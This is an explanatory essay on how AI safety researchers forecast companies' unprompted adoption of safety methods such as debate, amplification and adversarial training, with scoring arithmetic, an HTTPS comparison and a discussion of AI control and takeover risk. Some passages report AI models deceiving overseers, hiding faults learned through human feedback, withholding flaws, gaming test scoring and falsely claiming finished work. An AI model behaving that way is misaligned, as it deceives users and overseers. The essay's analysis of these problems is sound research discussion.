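# How well do AI safety researchers predict what AI companies will do, and how could their predictions be tested?

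## What do safety researchers predict about AI companies, and why does it matter?

AI safety research looks for ways to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Much of it produces methods for training models, testing them, or checking their work. These methods only help if they are used, and most of the people who could use them work at a handful of frontier companies, which train AI models near the current limit of capability. The safety community (researchers and organisations, inside and outside those companies, whose main motive is preventing catastrophe from advanced AI) therefore has to guess which methods the companies will adopt without being persuaded. A researcher who spends two years promoting a method that the companies would have adopted anyway has mostly wasted that time.

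In April 2022 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, wrote that he had been wrong to think companies would need persuading to use three ideas from the safety literature: adversarial training, debate and AI-assisted evaluation. He now expected engineers to use simple versions of them by default. He reasoned that people who use AI systems all day to answer questions would naturally use them to help evaluate the next system too. He also thought that setting one system against another, as debate does, was obvious and easy. The same reasoning appears in a note on *Buck's Shortform* (2019), his running page of brief comments.

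There are two claims here, and they are easy to run together. One is about whether companies will use the techniques: Shlegeris would find it surprising if they did not use them at all. The other is about how far they will go, and there he was unsure; companies might or might not push the techniques to their limits. He put no probability on either claim. (A reply from the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt does contain a figure, roughly 85%, but it is for alignment work succeeding overall, "mostly because most things one can think of doing will probably be done".)

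### The three methods, simple and full

Adversarial training means searching for inputs that a model handles especially badly and then training the model on them. If the search is broad enough, the model should stop making its worst mistakes before anyone relies on it.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, including Shlegeris, tried this on a deliberately modest task in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). One language model continued short stories by a sentence, and a second model, the filter, was meant to reject any sentence in which a character got hurt. Contractors wrote injuries that the filter missed, the team retrained the filter on them, and the contractors then attacked again with better tools. With software that suggested word substitutions, finding an injury the filter missed took 13 minutes against the original filter and 26 against the final one. Without the software,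 it took 20 minutes and then 44. Retraining therefore made attacks take about twice as long, but they still succeeded. On ordinary story passages, the filter missed 2 injuries out of 2,447 both before and after this work. The method is meant to avoid even one catastrophic failure in use, and doubling an attacker's time falls far short of that.

In a training method called debate, two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which one said the most true and useful things. Both systems are trained to win, and the method assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

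*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the original proposal, uses the example of choosing where to go on holiday. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first system points out that the passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge has to follow only this one line of argument, rather than compare every possible holiday. In the paper's single, small experiment, two programs argued over which digit a picture showed by revealing pixels to a weak classifier. With six pixels, the classifier got 88.9% right, against 59.4% without the debate.

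Irving and colleagues also worked out what debate could achieve in theory with a judge limited to fast (polynomial-time) computations in place of the human. This judge can settle questions in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify, by checking single answers. If it instead judges a long debate between perfect players, it can settle everything in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and also covers problems like perfect play in Go with a turn limit. Irving and colleagues did not expect real models to get that far. Still, a company that has one model criticize another's answer is doing only a minimal form of debate.

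Debate may be less useful when AI models judge it instead of humans. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while panels of AI judges did not improve significantly, regardless of their size. Human judges are slow and expensive, so a company that wants to use debate cheaply will be tempted to use AI judges.

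In AI-assisted evaluation, one model helps people grade another model's work. The more accurate grades are then used to train the next model, which can help people grade work that is harder to judge.

OpenAI tested a simple form of this. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to write criticisms of summaries, and graders who had those criticisms in front of them found about 50% more flaws. (The models may have held some back, in a sense: their ability to put a flaw into words showed no clear sign of catching up with their ability to detect that an answer was flawed.)

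The ambitious form is iterated amplification, also called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a scheme in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the results. The model is then trained to produce the combined answer directly. With copies of this slightly better model, the person can manage slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats. The method worked on five puzzle-like tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, using about twice as much computation per question as ordinary training. But a hand-written program stood in for the person, so the experiments don't show whether people can split up messy real problems this way.

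### Levels of adoption

Other researchers have made forecasts about IDA that seem to be the opposite of Shlegeris's. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists IDA among the techniques with a high "safety tax", meaning the effort and lost capability involved in making a system safe. It predicts that private frontier companies are unlikely to accept such a tax because they might fall behind. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gives the general rule that developers are more likely to implement a technique the less it complicates training and the less it reduces a model's general abilities.

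The two predictions conflict mostly in wording, and both could come true at the same company. Shlegeris was predicting that graders would ask a chatbot for help, a simple method that is easy to think of, cheap to run, and needs no research breakthrough. The 2025 prediction makes most sense as a claim about IDA as a whole training regime. In Shlegeris's revised view, Christiano and Irving had worked out where ordinary practice leads if people take it as far as it will go, but he left open whether anyone would.

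So a forecast needs to specify how far a company has taken the method. Four levels will do:

- The company has studied the method.
- The company has used it in one released model.
- The company uses it in all its flagship models.
- The company uses it as fully as its designers intended.

OpenAI had reached the lowest level for debate and amplification years before Shlegeris wrote, since its researchers published the 2018 papers. "Used at all" therefore has to mean used in at least one released model, or the forecast was already true when he made it. His doubt about limits concerns the top level. He didn't specify what would happen at the levels in between, how many companies would have to use the techniques, or by when.

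### What rides on the guess

Shlegeris thinks how much any of this should matter to a technical researcher depends on how AI progress goes. If dangerous systems arrive suddenly, the danger never looks much more obvious than it did in 2022, and most of the people working on it are those who already worry about catastrophe. Their job is then to find the technical problem and solve it, as in any research field.

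Under a gradual takeoff, powerful but not yet dangerous systems come into wide use first. They misbehave in smaller ways, customers and engineers notice, and companies put a lot of people onto fixing it. The safety community is then an early partner to a much larger workforce that hasn't arrived yet, and its best contribution is whatever that workforce will overlook or skimp on. Working out what that is takes what Shlegeris called "sociological predictions", guesses about which problems will be obvious to which people, and when. (Commenters disputed parts of this straight away, one of them on the ground that companies would train systems to conceal their faults.)

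An invented example shows why these predictions matter. Suppose a method is worth 10 units of safety if companies adopt it, and a researcher's work would make adoption certain. The work adds value only if companies would not have adopted the method anyway, so its expected value is 10 × (1 − p), where p is the chance of unprompted adoption. Adoption is unprompted if it would have happened without the safety community's research, staff or pressure, and without a legal requirement. If p is 95%, the work adds 0.5 units. If the true chance is 70%, it adds 3 units, six times as much. A small change in p makes a larger proportional difference when p is close to 100%. Lowering p from 50% to 45% raises the value of the work by a tenth, while lowering it from 95% to 90% doubles it.

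The calculation changes again when simple and full use are counted separately. Suppose 3 of the 10 units come from simple use, which has a 95% chance of happening anyway, and the other 7 come only from full use, which has a 20% chance. Making simple use certain would add 0.15 units, while making full use certain would add 5.6. Someone who believed both of Shlegeris's claims would therefore leave simple use to the companies and work on whatever keeps them from full use.

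Funders face the same choice with larger sums. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) warn that funders who ignore what companies are likely to do may duplicate the companies' work. They sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about improving human feedback, the category that includes debate and IDA. Two were about safety by design, one was about "model organisms" (models built to misbehave so that researchers can study them), and none were about the safety of many AI systems interacting. Delaney and colleagues did not expect the companies' incentives to work on those last three areas to grow much, and thought progress there might be slow unless governments, philanthropists or academics contributed.

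The opposite mistake is to rely on companies to use a method when they won't. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and developing better ones won't be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to adopt them.

### Scoring a forecaster

Since a difference of a few percentage points matters so much, it would be useful to know how good the people making these guesses are at forecasting. One measure is calibration, which is how closely the probabilities a forecaster states match how often the predicted things happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 80% of the things they call 80% likely will happen.

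The Brier score measures the error in probability forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over all the forecasts. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a researcher makes ten forecasts that companies will adopt some method, and eight come true. If the researcher said 95% each time, which was overconfident, the score is (8 × 0.05² + 2 × 0.95²) / 10 = 0.1825, and almost all of that penalty comes from the two misses. Saying 80% each time would have scored (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.16. On the ten-unit method above, a forecaster at 80% values the work at 2 units and a forecaster at 95% values it at 0.5, a fourfold difference, even though the scores here differ by only 0.0225.

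The researcher who says 80% every time is perfectly calibrated on this record without identifying which two methods companies will ignore. A researcher who said 95% for the eight predictions that came true and 20% for the two that didn't would score 0.01. Ten forecasts are also a small sample. Even if 95% were the right probability for each, two or more would miss about 9% of the time. That figure assumes the cases are independent, which decisions at rival companies probably aren't.

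To use "it would be surprising" in this arithmetic, somebody first has to turn it into a probability and attach a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether the forecast came true. "Surprising" could mean a 20% chance that companies don't use the methods, or a 1% chance. Work on the ten-unit method would be worth 2 units in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

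## How do researchers arrive at these forecasts, and what could bias them?

Shlegeris made his 2022 forecast by imagining what would seem obvious to an engineer at work. In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022), he summed up the resulting view as "IDA is futurism, not a proposal", a slogan he admitted was slightly exaggerated.

Anyone can forecast this way without inside information. But the forecaster has usually spent years thinking about safety, and may find a method obvious that a busy engineer would never consider. Even an engineer who does think of the method may not get round to using it.

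Another approach is to estimate how much expense or trouble a method would cause the company. The rule in *Alignment Pretraining* that developers prefer whatever complicates training least is a forecast of this kind. Costs are hard to measure, though. The blogger Scott Alexander put the overhead of the safety rules under discussion in the US at 1–2%, partly by comparing about $25 million of internal testing with $25 billion of training runs. (Those two figures alone give 0.1%.) Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* disputes the measurement, pointing out that the major companies already spend enormous sums on interim evaluations and on monitoring how models behave. The estimate depends heavily on whether that spending counts as safety or as ordinary product testing. Estimates in money also omit inconvenience, which Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind thinks almost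 every useful measure causes for somebody.

Forecasters can also use what companies say, although they usually have to make a company's statement more precise first. Redwood Research published an essay that tried to do this for Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027. The essay defined the prediction precisely enough to be judged true or false, described what would have to happen along the way, and put the chance at around 6%. That forecast was about capabilities, but a company's safety promises also need to be made precise before anyone can score them.

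Public statements leave out a good deal. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), Shlegeris and his colleague Anders Cairns Woodruff guess that the information from a job at a frontier company would be worth about as much to Shlegeris as seeing 2.5 months into the future. That estimate covers everything that might help make AI go well, but they think outsiders miss most about safety work: which alignment problems come up in current models, how staff fix them, and how companies train a model's character. Outsiders also struggle to judge how people at a company would react to evidence that a model was misaligned (pursuing aims its developers didn't intend). Forecasts of adoption depend on this kind of information, so 2.5 months probably understates outsiders' handicap in making them.

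### A comparison with encrypted web traffic

Forecasters can look at actual adoption rates in other industries. One example is HTTPS, which encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website so that nobody in between can read or alter it. Browsers have supported it since the mid-1990s, and it is now cheap for most sites.

Some of the figures below are Firefox browser data reported by EFF, a digital-rights group. Others come from Google's Chrome developers, who published them in *Here's to more HTTPS on the web!* (Chromium Blog, 2016) and *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). Helme's *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026* counts how many of the top million websites redirect visitors to HTTPS.

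| Year | Measure | HTTPS use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Pages loaded in Firefox | 27% | EFF |
| 2015 | Pages loaded in Chrome | 30–45% | Thompson and colleagues |
| 2015 | Top million websites | 62,043 sites (under 7% of those responding) | Helme |
| 2016 | Pages loaded in Chrome | more than half | Chromium Blog |
| about 2020 | Pages loaded in Chrome | 95–99% | Thompson and colleagues |
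| 2022 | Top million websites | 589,979 sites | Helme |
| 2023 | Pages loaded in Firefox | 78% | EFF |
| 2026 | Top million websites | 658,038 sites | Helme |

HTTPS, a cheap safety practice, went from a minority of Chrome page loads to nearly all of them in about five years. But measured adoption depends heavily on whether we count sites or page loads. In 2015 fewer than 7% of sites redirected to HTTPS, while at least 30% of Chrome page loads used it, partly because popular sites tend to adopt security measures first. Similarly, a forecast that most AI use will involve a method could come true even if nearly every AI company was forecast to use it and many don't.

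The case is less encouraging for anyone predicting that a practice will spread unprompted. HTTPS had been available for nearly two decades when it stood at 27%. Chromium Blog attributes this to the difficulty of moving sites over, which it says Google was working with others to reduce. The nonprofit Let's Encrypt then began giving away certificates, the credentials a site needs for HTTPS. Its director, in *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025), puts the encrypted share of page loads at 39% when the service started and over 95% in many parts of the world ten years later. Aas claims a leading role for Let's Encrypt in that rise, but not all the credit. Chrome also began labelling unencrypted sites "Not Secure". HTTPS spread fast after outsiders made it cheaper to adopt and embarrassing to lack, so the figures can't show how far it would have spread without them.

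HTTPS growth in Chrome then levelled off. Most of the remaining unencrypted traffic goes to private addresses, such as pages on a company's internal network, where certificates are still complicated to get. Excluding those addresses raises the HTTPS share on Linux computers from 84% to nearly 97%. But difficulty doesn't explain all the unencrypted traffic. Thompson and colleagues contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted page loads, and concluded that for many of them switching wasn't especially hard and "simply has not received attention". Many of their sites used HTTP only for an instant redirect that visitors never saw.

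Anyone can check whether a website uses HTTPS by visiting it, but nobody outside a frontier AI company can see how the company graded its training data.

### Trading safety against usefulness

Shlegeris built his safety-usefulness tradeoff model on reasoning about what developers give up for safety, and examined its assumptions in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026). In the model, a developer can make an AI system safer by making it less useful, but will accept only a limited loss of usefulness, called the safety budget. Safety can increase if researchers invent techniques that provide more of it for the same loss, or if someone gets the developer to accept a larger loss.

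The model fits a developer who fully shares the safety researcher's beliefs and values but has to hurry, perhaps because a competitor is a year behind and letting them catch up would be disastrous. It also fits a developer who cares much less about these risks but will make concessions to worried staff, up to a fixed limit, as long as the staff choose them. In both cases, the person choosing wants the largest reduction in risk for the time and resources used.

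Suppose a company will accept a six-day delay to a release and is considering three measures. The numbers are invented, and the reductions in risk can be added together.

| Measure | Delay | Risk removed | Risk removed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated monitoring of the model's use inside the company | 2 days | 8 units | 4 |
| Extra adversarial training | 4 days | 10 units | 2.5 |
| Review by outside experts, with a public report | 6 days | 9 units | 1.5 |

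The company chooses monitoring and adversarial training, which together take six days and remove 18 units. The review would also take six days but remove only 9. With twelve days, the company could do all three and remove 27.

Suppose researchers find a way to do the review in three days. A company with a budget of six days could then fit the review alongside monitoring, but it wouldn't change its plans, because the two together remove 17 units, one fewer than its current choice removes. A forecaster who knew only that the review had become much quicker would probably have raised their estimate of the chance that the company would adopt it. To get this right, the forecaster would also need to know the size of the budget and what else the company could spend it on.

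A developer's safety budget can change, since evidence that convinces the developer of a danger makes it willing to spend more on preventing it. Shlegeris also thinks a reasonable developer in a hurry will spend more on safety as it becomes more capable, because extra progress is worth less to it. He expects this effect to be weak in practice, since technical advances leak to rivals.

### When the company has someone else to satisfy

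This arithmetic assumes that whoever spends the budget wants those 18 units. Shlegeris argues that companies will often be trying to satisfy someone with different beliefs or priorities. If the pressure comes from employees who haven't thought much about the subject, the company will choose whatever calms them using the least of the budget. If the pressure comes from outside assessors, the company will work on the points those assessors can justify to their own audience, since they have to concentrate on those. A legislature has to pick its measures in advance, based partly on what outsiders can verify, and companies will lobby to change them.

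Suppose that in the invented example, a regulator wants evidence of safety but has no access to the company's systems. The regulator would be satisfied by a public report from a review by outside experts, but could not see monitoring or extra training. The company therefore chooses the review, which takes the same six days and removes 9 units of risk. A forecaster who ranked the measures by risk removed per day would have been wrong about all three.

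A law could in principle avoid this by capping the total risk a company may impose and letting the company find the cheapest way to comply. Shlegeris doesn't expect that to work. He thinks companies will be creating roughly a 10% or 20% chance of AI takeover each year, which he expects regulators would find insane if they believed it. If a company's official assessment put the risk below a legal limit, he would almost certainly distrust the assessment.

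He thinks cases of outside pressure are plausibly more important than the ones his model handles. Those cases depend on political feasibility, which is how much effort it takes to get a company to do something. Cost to the company is an important part of feasibility, but perhaps less than half. The rest includes how easy the request is to understand, who happens to like it, and how easily anyone can check that the company has complied.

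Shlegeris supports this with reasoning about incentives, not with adoption data. The unnoticed web redirects support him slightly, since those sites put off an easy change for years while nobody could see the problem. But visibility should matter most for measures that a company has no other reason to adopt. An engineer might ask a model to help grade answers because it saves time, even though this is almost invisible from outside. For the simple methods in the 2022 forecast, effort and convenience may therefore still predict adoption better than visibility, which may matter more when a measure slows the company down.

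### Ten people on the inside

Some of the pressure on a company may come from a few of its own employees. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Shlegeris imagines a company that says it cares about AI risk but doesn't take misalignment very seriously, apart from ten employees who do. They have little influence, and all they can do is make it easier for the company to let them carry on than to fire them. Their safety measures have to use little computing power (he sometimes imagines them having 3% of the company's total). The measures also have to require almost no effort from colleagues, because the company will reverse anything that makes other people's work harder.

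Shlegeris called it "scarily plausible" that the world would end up in such a situation, and believed ten thoughtful people could still reduce the risk substantially. His Redwood colleague Ryan Greenblatt describes a similar situation as Plan D in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of AI takeover range from 7% with strong international cooperation (Plan A) to 75% with almost no dedicated effort (Plan E), so a forecast depends heavily on how much willingness to address the risk the forecaster assumes.

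The scenario gives a different reason to expect companies to adopt easy measures than Shlegeris gave in 2022, when he was predicting what engineers with no particular interest in catastrophic risk would do. The ten employees belong to the safety community, so if a measure depends on them, the company isn't adopting it unprompted. A company that employed nobody like them might never adopt it.

One commenter objected that Shlegeris "far overestimates the influence and resources" of such staff. Part of the dispute was about what share of the company's computing power they would get. Ten people among a thousand researchers would get 1% by headcount. The commenter who had persuaded Shlegeris to raise his estimate to 3% thought they could get more than that because some of their projects, such as monitoring how staff use models, would be easy to justify for other reasons. Shah went as low as 0.3%,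 arguing that the company would consider their work less useful than everyone else's. A commenter suggested in another reply that 3% would probably exceed even the computing power that OpenAI had promised its superalignment team, a group working on the control of much smarter systems, and then withdrawn. None of these estimates is based on what a real team in this position received.

Shah thought people could do useful safety work with 0.3%. His larger concern was that ten safety researchers chosen at random probably wouldn't accomplish much, and someone who replied conceded that some of the ten would need unusual hustle and political skill. Other commenters worried that a company might keep its teams from sharing information, stop hiring people who worry about misalignment, or move its most important work into a small secret group. If the objectors are right, even measures that require little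 from a company will be applied less consistently than the scenario suggests, and a lot will depend on who the ten are.

In June 2026 Shlegeris still thought it reasonably likely that a few employees using techniques that demand little of their company would be an important source of risk reduction. But he had become less keen on this approach, and put relatively more weight on pushing companies to make bigger sacrifices. This was a change in what he wanted people to work on, and he didn't say that companies had become more willing to make such sacrifices.

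### Which way would the biases push?

Shlegeris also thinks that many people in AI safety have a skewed picture of companies and give far too much attention to scenarios in which companies accept seriously burdensome measures. He sees two causes. Company staff have an incentive not to say how little delay their employer would tolerate, because that would make it look reckless. Safety-minded people outside the companies feel awkward saying openly that companies may take only precautions that demand little of them. They worry about shifting the Overton window, the range of positions that people treat as acceptable, and they hope that a company that refuses a large request will feel more obliged to grant a smaller one. As a result, he thinks, researchers put too much effort into safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptably low. Greenblatt also doubts that companies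 will produce safety cases to a high standard if powerful AI arrives soon.

Both pressures would push forecasts of demanding measures upwards, but the direction is unclear for simple methods. Staff who want their company to look responsible will readily mention the simple methods it uses, but companies also keep much of their training private, so outsiders may miss methods already in use. An outsider bargaining for a large concession also has little reason to discuss what companies would do anyway. Someone who accepts Shlegeris's explanation should therefore lower their estimates for demanding measures, but not by the same amount for simple ones.

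What people say publicly may also differ from what they expect. An activist may demand a year's delay while privately expecting a week. The demand doesn't bias the activist's own forecast, but it misleads a newcomer who reads it as a prediction.

Shlegeris offered his explanation as an observation, without a survey or recorded forecasts, but it has some indirect support. He and Woodruff mention that the company researchers he knows through AI safety usually tell him only what their employers would approve of. In the discussion of *Ten people on the inside*, a former OpenAI employee described many of the policies that safety advocates had pushed, including some of the commenter's own, as "mostly kayfabe", the wrestling term for keeping up a staged performance, meaning that they were useful more for signalling commitment than for their effects. Another commenter counted around six people who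 had criticized OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. This is consistent with staff holding back while employed, though the people who leave may also be the ones who disagreed most.

However, many staff have spoken up. According to the think tank IFP, over 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The signatories warned that automating this research would pose serious risks and that companies were close to automating it fully. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the signatory list from 28 July, has 1,134 entries, some of them anonymous. The named signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic.

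The letter makes it hard to argue that staff won't discuss danger in public. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim, because asking governments to set the pace for every company doesn't show how long a delay the signatories' own employers would accept if they had to act alone. Nearly a quarter of the signatories on the 28 July list (267) had withheld their names.

Shlegeris may be biased in the opposite direction. Redwood works on low-budget safety techniques, which are worth more if companies refuse to pay for anything else. In 2026 he worried that his practice at seeing things from a company's side had biased him towards asking what people with little influence can do, rather than how to change companies' behaviour in a major way. If this bias has affected his forecasts as well as his choice of projects, he will have underestimated how much companies could be brought to accept.

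## Why might nearly every company adopt simple safety methods unprompted?

The simplest reason to expect a company to use a safety method is that it also improves the product. Shlegeris's engineers ask a model to help grade answers because it saves them time. Customers who pay for a coding assistant want code that works and an honest report when it doesn't, so making a model more truthful also makes it easier to sell.

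Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, made a similar argument when AI Impacts, a research group, interviewed him and others who were relatively optimistic about AI. He said developers were finding that they couldn't write down a formula for everything they wanted a system to do, so they were paying more attention to imitation learning, in which a system learns by copying people (Bergal, 2020, *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*). Imitation learning solved a much narrower version of a problem safety researchers cared about. Gleave expected developers to work on broader versions as AI advanced, because valuable products would require it.

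*Different senses of alignment by default* describes a stronger form of this view, the belief that ordinary market incentives are enough to stop companies deploying dangerously misaligned systems. This goes much further than expecting companies to adopt a few useful methods, because the incentives would also have to make a company hold back a product it could sell.

Gleave himself doubted that the incentives would work early enough. He thought AI researchers had become almost obsessed with flashy results, and he didn't expect them to put much effort into reliability until they faced strong commercial or outside pressure. He said self-driving cars had a reasonably good safety record, but that the risks in that field are very obvious.

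These two views are compatible if companies mostly fix what customers complain about. A coding assistant that breaks a customer's program costs its maker money straight away, but a model that would misbehave only when it had a real chance of seizing power costs its maker nothing until then.

### Small failures before large ones

A lot depends on whether dangerous faults first appear in a harmless form. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at UC Berkeley, thought they would. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), he guessed there was roughly a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even with no further effort from longtermists (people who give great weight to the long-term future, many of whom work on AI risk).

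His main reason was that he expected AI to advance gradually. Systems would fail in survivable ways before they could fail in ways that killed everyone, and researchers would learn from the early failures. If AI went from below human level to vastly above it within a week, he would put the chance of doom at 70% or more. He had deception in mind. He found it hard to imagine AI causing extinction without deceiving people, and he would be very surprised if nobody had caught a weaker system deceiving people first. He also expected more powerful systems to be easier to understand, because they would use concepts closer to human ones. Researchers might, for example, look inside a network and find the part that detects whether one person is deceiving another.

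None of this helps if researchers just cover up the symptom and release the system again, as Shah knew some of his colleagues expected. He gave fairness as a counterexample: someone noticed that AI systems weren't particularly fair, and soon there was "a ton of research into fairness". Companies kept using the systems in the meantime, which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed the unfairness.

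The analogy is good evidence that researchers will study a problem once they have seen it, but research is only the lowest level of adoption. The analogy is much weaker evidence that companies will change every product, or hold one back until the problem is solved.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, made a similar objection to Shlegeris's forecast. He argued that a practice can be widely considered a good idea and still be far from universal. For example, by Shah's account, unfair machine learning systems remained in use while a large research effort on bias was under way.

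The gap also grows with the number of companies. If ten companies decide independently, and each is 95% likely to use some method, two or more holdouts are unlikely. But the chance that all ten use it is only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, though they are more likely to agree if they copy each other. "Nearly every company" can therefore be a fairly safe forecast even when there is a 40% chance that at least one company doesn't use the method. One holdout may be tolerable when the method reduces bias, because an unfair hiring tool mostly harms the people who apply through it, but one company's uncontrollable AI system could harm everybody.

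After the interview, another researcher suggested to Shah that people might notice deception early but wrongly believe they had fixed it. Shah answered that after a few failures they would at least know to expect it. The researcher replied that the systems would be getting smarter in the meantime, and that only one person in charge of a big team had to get it wrong. Shah hoped that shareholders, laws and colleagues would restrain such a person, but he didn't think this ruled the scenario out.

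Newer evidence suggests that some faults are easy to correct once somebody has seen them. *Alignment will happen by default* (2025) cites an experiment in which a model had an opportunity for insider trading. Instructions that strongly discouraged the misbehaviour reduced it to nearly 0%, and instructions that strongly encouraged it raised it to nearly 100%. Writing such an instruction takes a company almost no effort, but somebody has to think of the misbehaviour first. A reply to the essay lists several problems that surprised developers, including coding models that exploited flaws in how their work was scored. The respondent thought misalignment looked at least as hard a problem as it had a year before.

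The economics blogger Nicholas Decker defends fixing AI problems as they come up, as the aviation industry does. There is no grand theory of why aircraft crash. When metal fatigue brings one down, the authorities require engine inspections, and everyone moves on to the next fault. Scott Alexander's reply, in Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker in Hell*, is a story in which slow, dim demons enslave Decker and beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape. He soon stops doing both. Encouraged, the demons plan to make a million copies of him, give the copies superhuman strength, and handle any new problems the same way. Decker can see that he has learned to obey only while the demons can punish him.

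Alexander thinks AI falls somewhere between aircraft, which can't hide a cracked engine from an inspector, and people, who may hide their faults, but that nobody knows exactly where. After OpenAI models cheated on a badly designed test in 2026, he thought companies seemed committed to fixing the specific flaw, but he was more worried about what training as a whole rewards. If he is right, companies could quickly correct each fault they find and still have a system that behaves well only under supervision.

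### Problems customers can't see

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doesn't expect gradual progress to make the danger more obvious, even though he accepts that many of the relevant faults will appear early. Commenting on *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, he argued that companies will train their systems to conceal those faults. His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more common. This teaches a model to avoid answers that people label as bad, which isn't quite the same as avoiding bad answers. Because people don't see the hidden problems, he expects the systems that seem most successful, and that sell, to be the ones whose training favoured hiding them.

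Shlegeris replied that people would notice anyway. If the public used RLHF models widely, he expected it to become pretty obvious that the models were somewhat misaligned. Most machine-learning researchers, he thought, already agreed that Facebook's news feed pursued clicks in ways people were somewhat unhappy about, and they knew this largely from using it. (Another reply predicted that small AI catastrophes would help to make the larger risk obvious.)

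Wentworth thought this left out what happened next. Users disliked the feed, so Facebook switched to a measure that depended less on clicks. Users have less reason to object to a feed that shows them only what they already believe, because their own feed looks fine to them. Other people still saw the problem and pressed Facebook into changing its measures again. Wentworth worried about harms that nobody notices or connects with the feed, and he suspected that fixing the visible problems creates more of them. He said Facebook had responded to misinformation by promoting an official account of events that was itself often wrong, and that an error is much harder to detect when most official sources share it.

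It is hard to know what would count as evidence here. Wentworth himself said there was no widely recognized example of a properly invisible problem, and probably wouldn't be one soon, because most people don't notice such problems. His history also includes two corrections, the second of which supports Shlegeris's view because Facebook changed something that individual users had little reason to complain about. Adoption under that sort of public pressure can still count as unprompted, as long as the safety community isn't behind the pressure.

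Coding models offer a small test. Another comment on *Alignment will happen by default* describes a model that struggles with a task for more than five minutes, cuts corners, and then outputs a claim that everything works, without drawing attention to the shortcuts. This is roughly the concealment Wentworth predicted. Someone noticed it in this case, but a customer who didn't check the code would have been satisfied.

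Wentworth could agree with Shlegeris on the chance that companies will adopt simple methods, since his objection is mainly about how much safety those methods would bring. He pointed out that several major organisations had embraced one of them, RLHF, in the months before he wrote. The safety benefit may also differ between methods. RLHF on its own rewards a model for satisfying the person rating it, but AI-assisted evaluation helps that person find flaws, as it did in OpenAI's experiment with summaries. A company that uses both should see more of its models' faults than one that uses only RLHF, unless the model writing the criticisms has also learned to leave things out.

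### Developers would suffer too

Shah also expected AI developers to be careful because extinction would be just as bad for them as for everyone else. He disliked the common comparison with nuclear weapons because a country can drop a nuclear bomb without destroying itself, while a developer that releases an uncontrollable AI system is one of the victims. He could imagine the US and China each believing that whoever built advanced AI first would "win the universe", which would make him a bit worried. But he thought the threat of extinction would make even them behave much less riskily, because it is worse than losing.

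Shah also doubted that there would be anything to win in an AI race, because capabilities would keep improving and at no point could anyone say the race was over. The researcher who had pressed him about deception saw this as a danger, since nobody would ever feel free to slow down and test for safety, and Shah thought that seemed right.

A commenter on the interview pointed out that developers' self-interest accounts for only a small part of the harm. Counting only people alive today, even China or India would bear less than half of the loss from a global catastrophe, and most countries would bear less than 1%. Future generations, who have no say, would bear far more. The commenter therefore expected developers to take some care, but far less than they should. Shah agreed, and said this was why he worked on alignment. He thought the risk should certainly be below 1% from an altruistic point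 of view, but he estimated it at 10%.

Self-interest also depends on what developers believe. Ajeya Cotra argued in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (Cold Takes, 2022) that if companies race to train ever more powerful models using human feedback, an AI takeover is the most likely result unless someone makes specific efforts to prevent it. A chief executive who agrees with Cotra has a strong selfish reason to make those efforts. One who expects ordinary training to turn out fine has no such reason, and may take the same risk without realizing it. Even an executive who fears a takeover might instead hire security guards, lobby for a treaty or try to finish first. Self-interest therefore gives some reason to expect caution, but it doesn't help much in predicting whether a company will use debate or adversarial training.

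### What the 90% covers

Shah's 90% assumes a world in which the safety field vanished but its existing work remained, along with conscientious AI researchers who owed nothing to that field. Companies in that world could still read the papers on debate and amplification, whereas the strict definition of unprompted adoption assumes that the safety community's research doesn't exist. The 90% also measures something other than adoption.

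The figure is also consistent with different chances that companies adopt simple methods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity survives 95% of the time if companies adopt them and 70% of the time if they don't. An overall survival estimate of 90% then implies an 80% chance of adoption, because 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. If the chance of survival without the methods is instead 85%, perhaps because AI turns out to be fairly safe anyway, the same estimate implies only a 50% chance of adoption. Shah gave several reasons for optimism unrelated to company behaviour. For example, he doubted that AI systems would pursue a single fixed goal, as many arguments for catastrophe assume they would.

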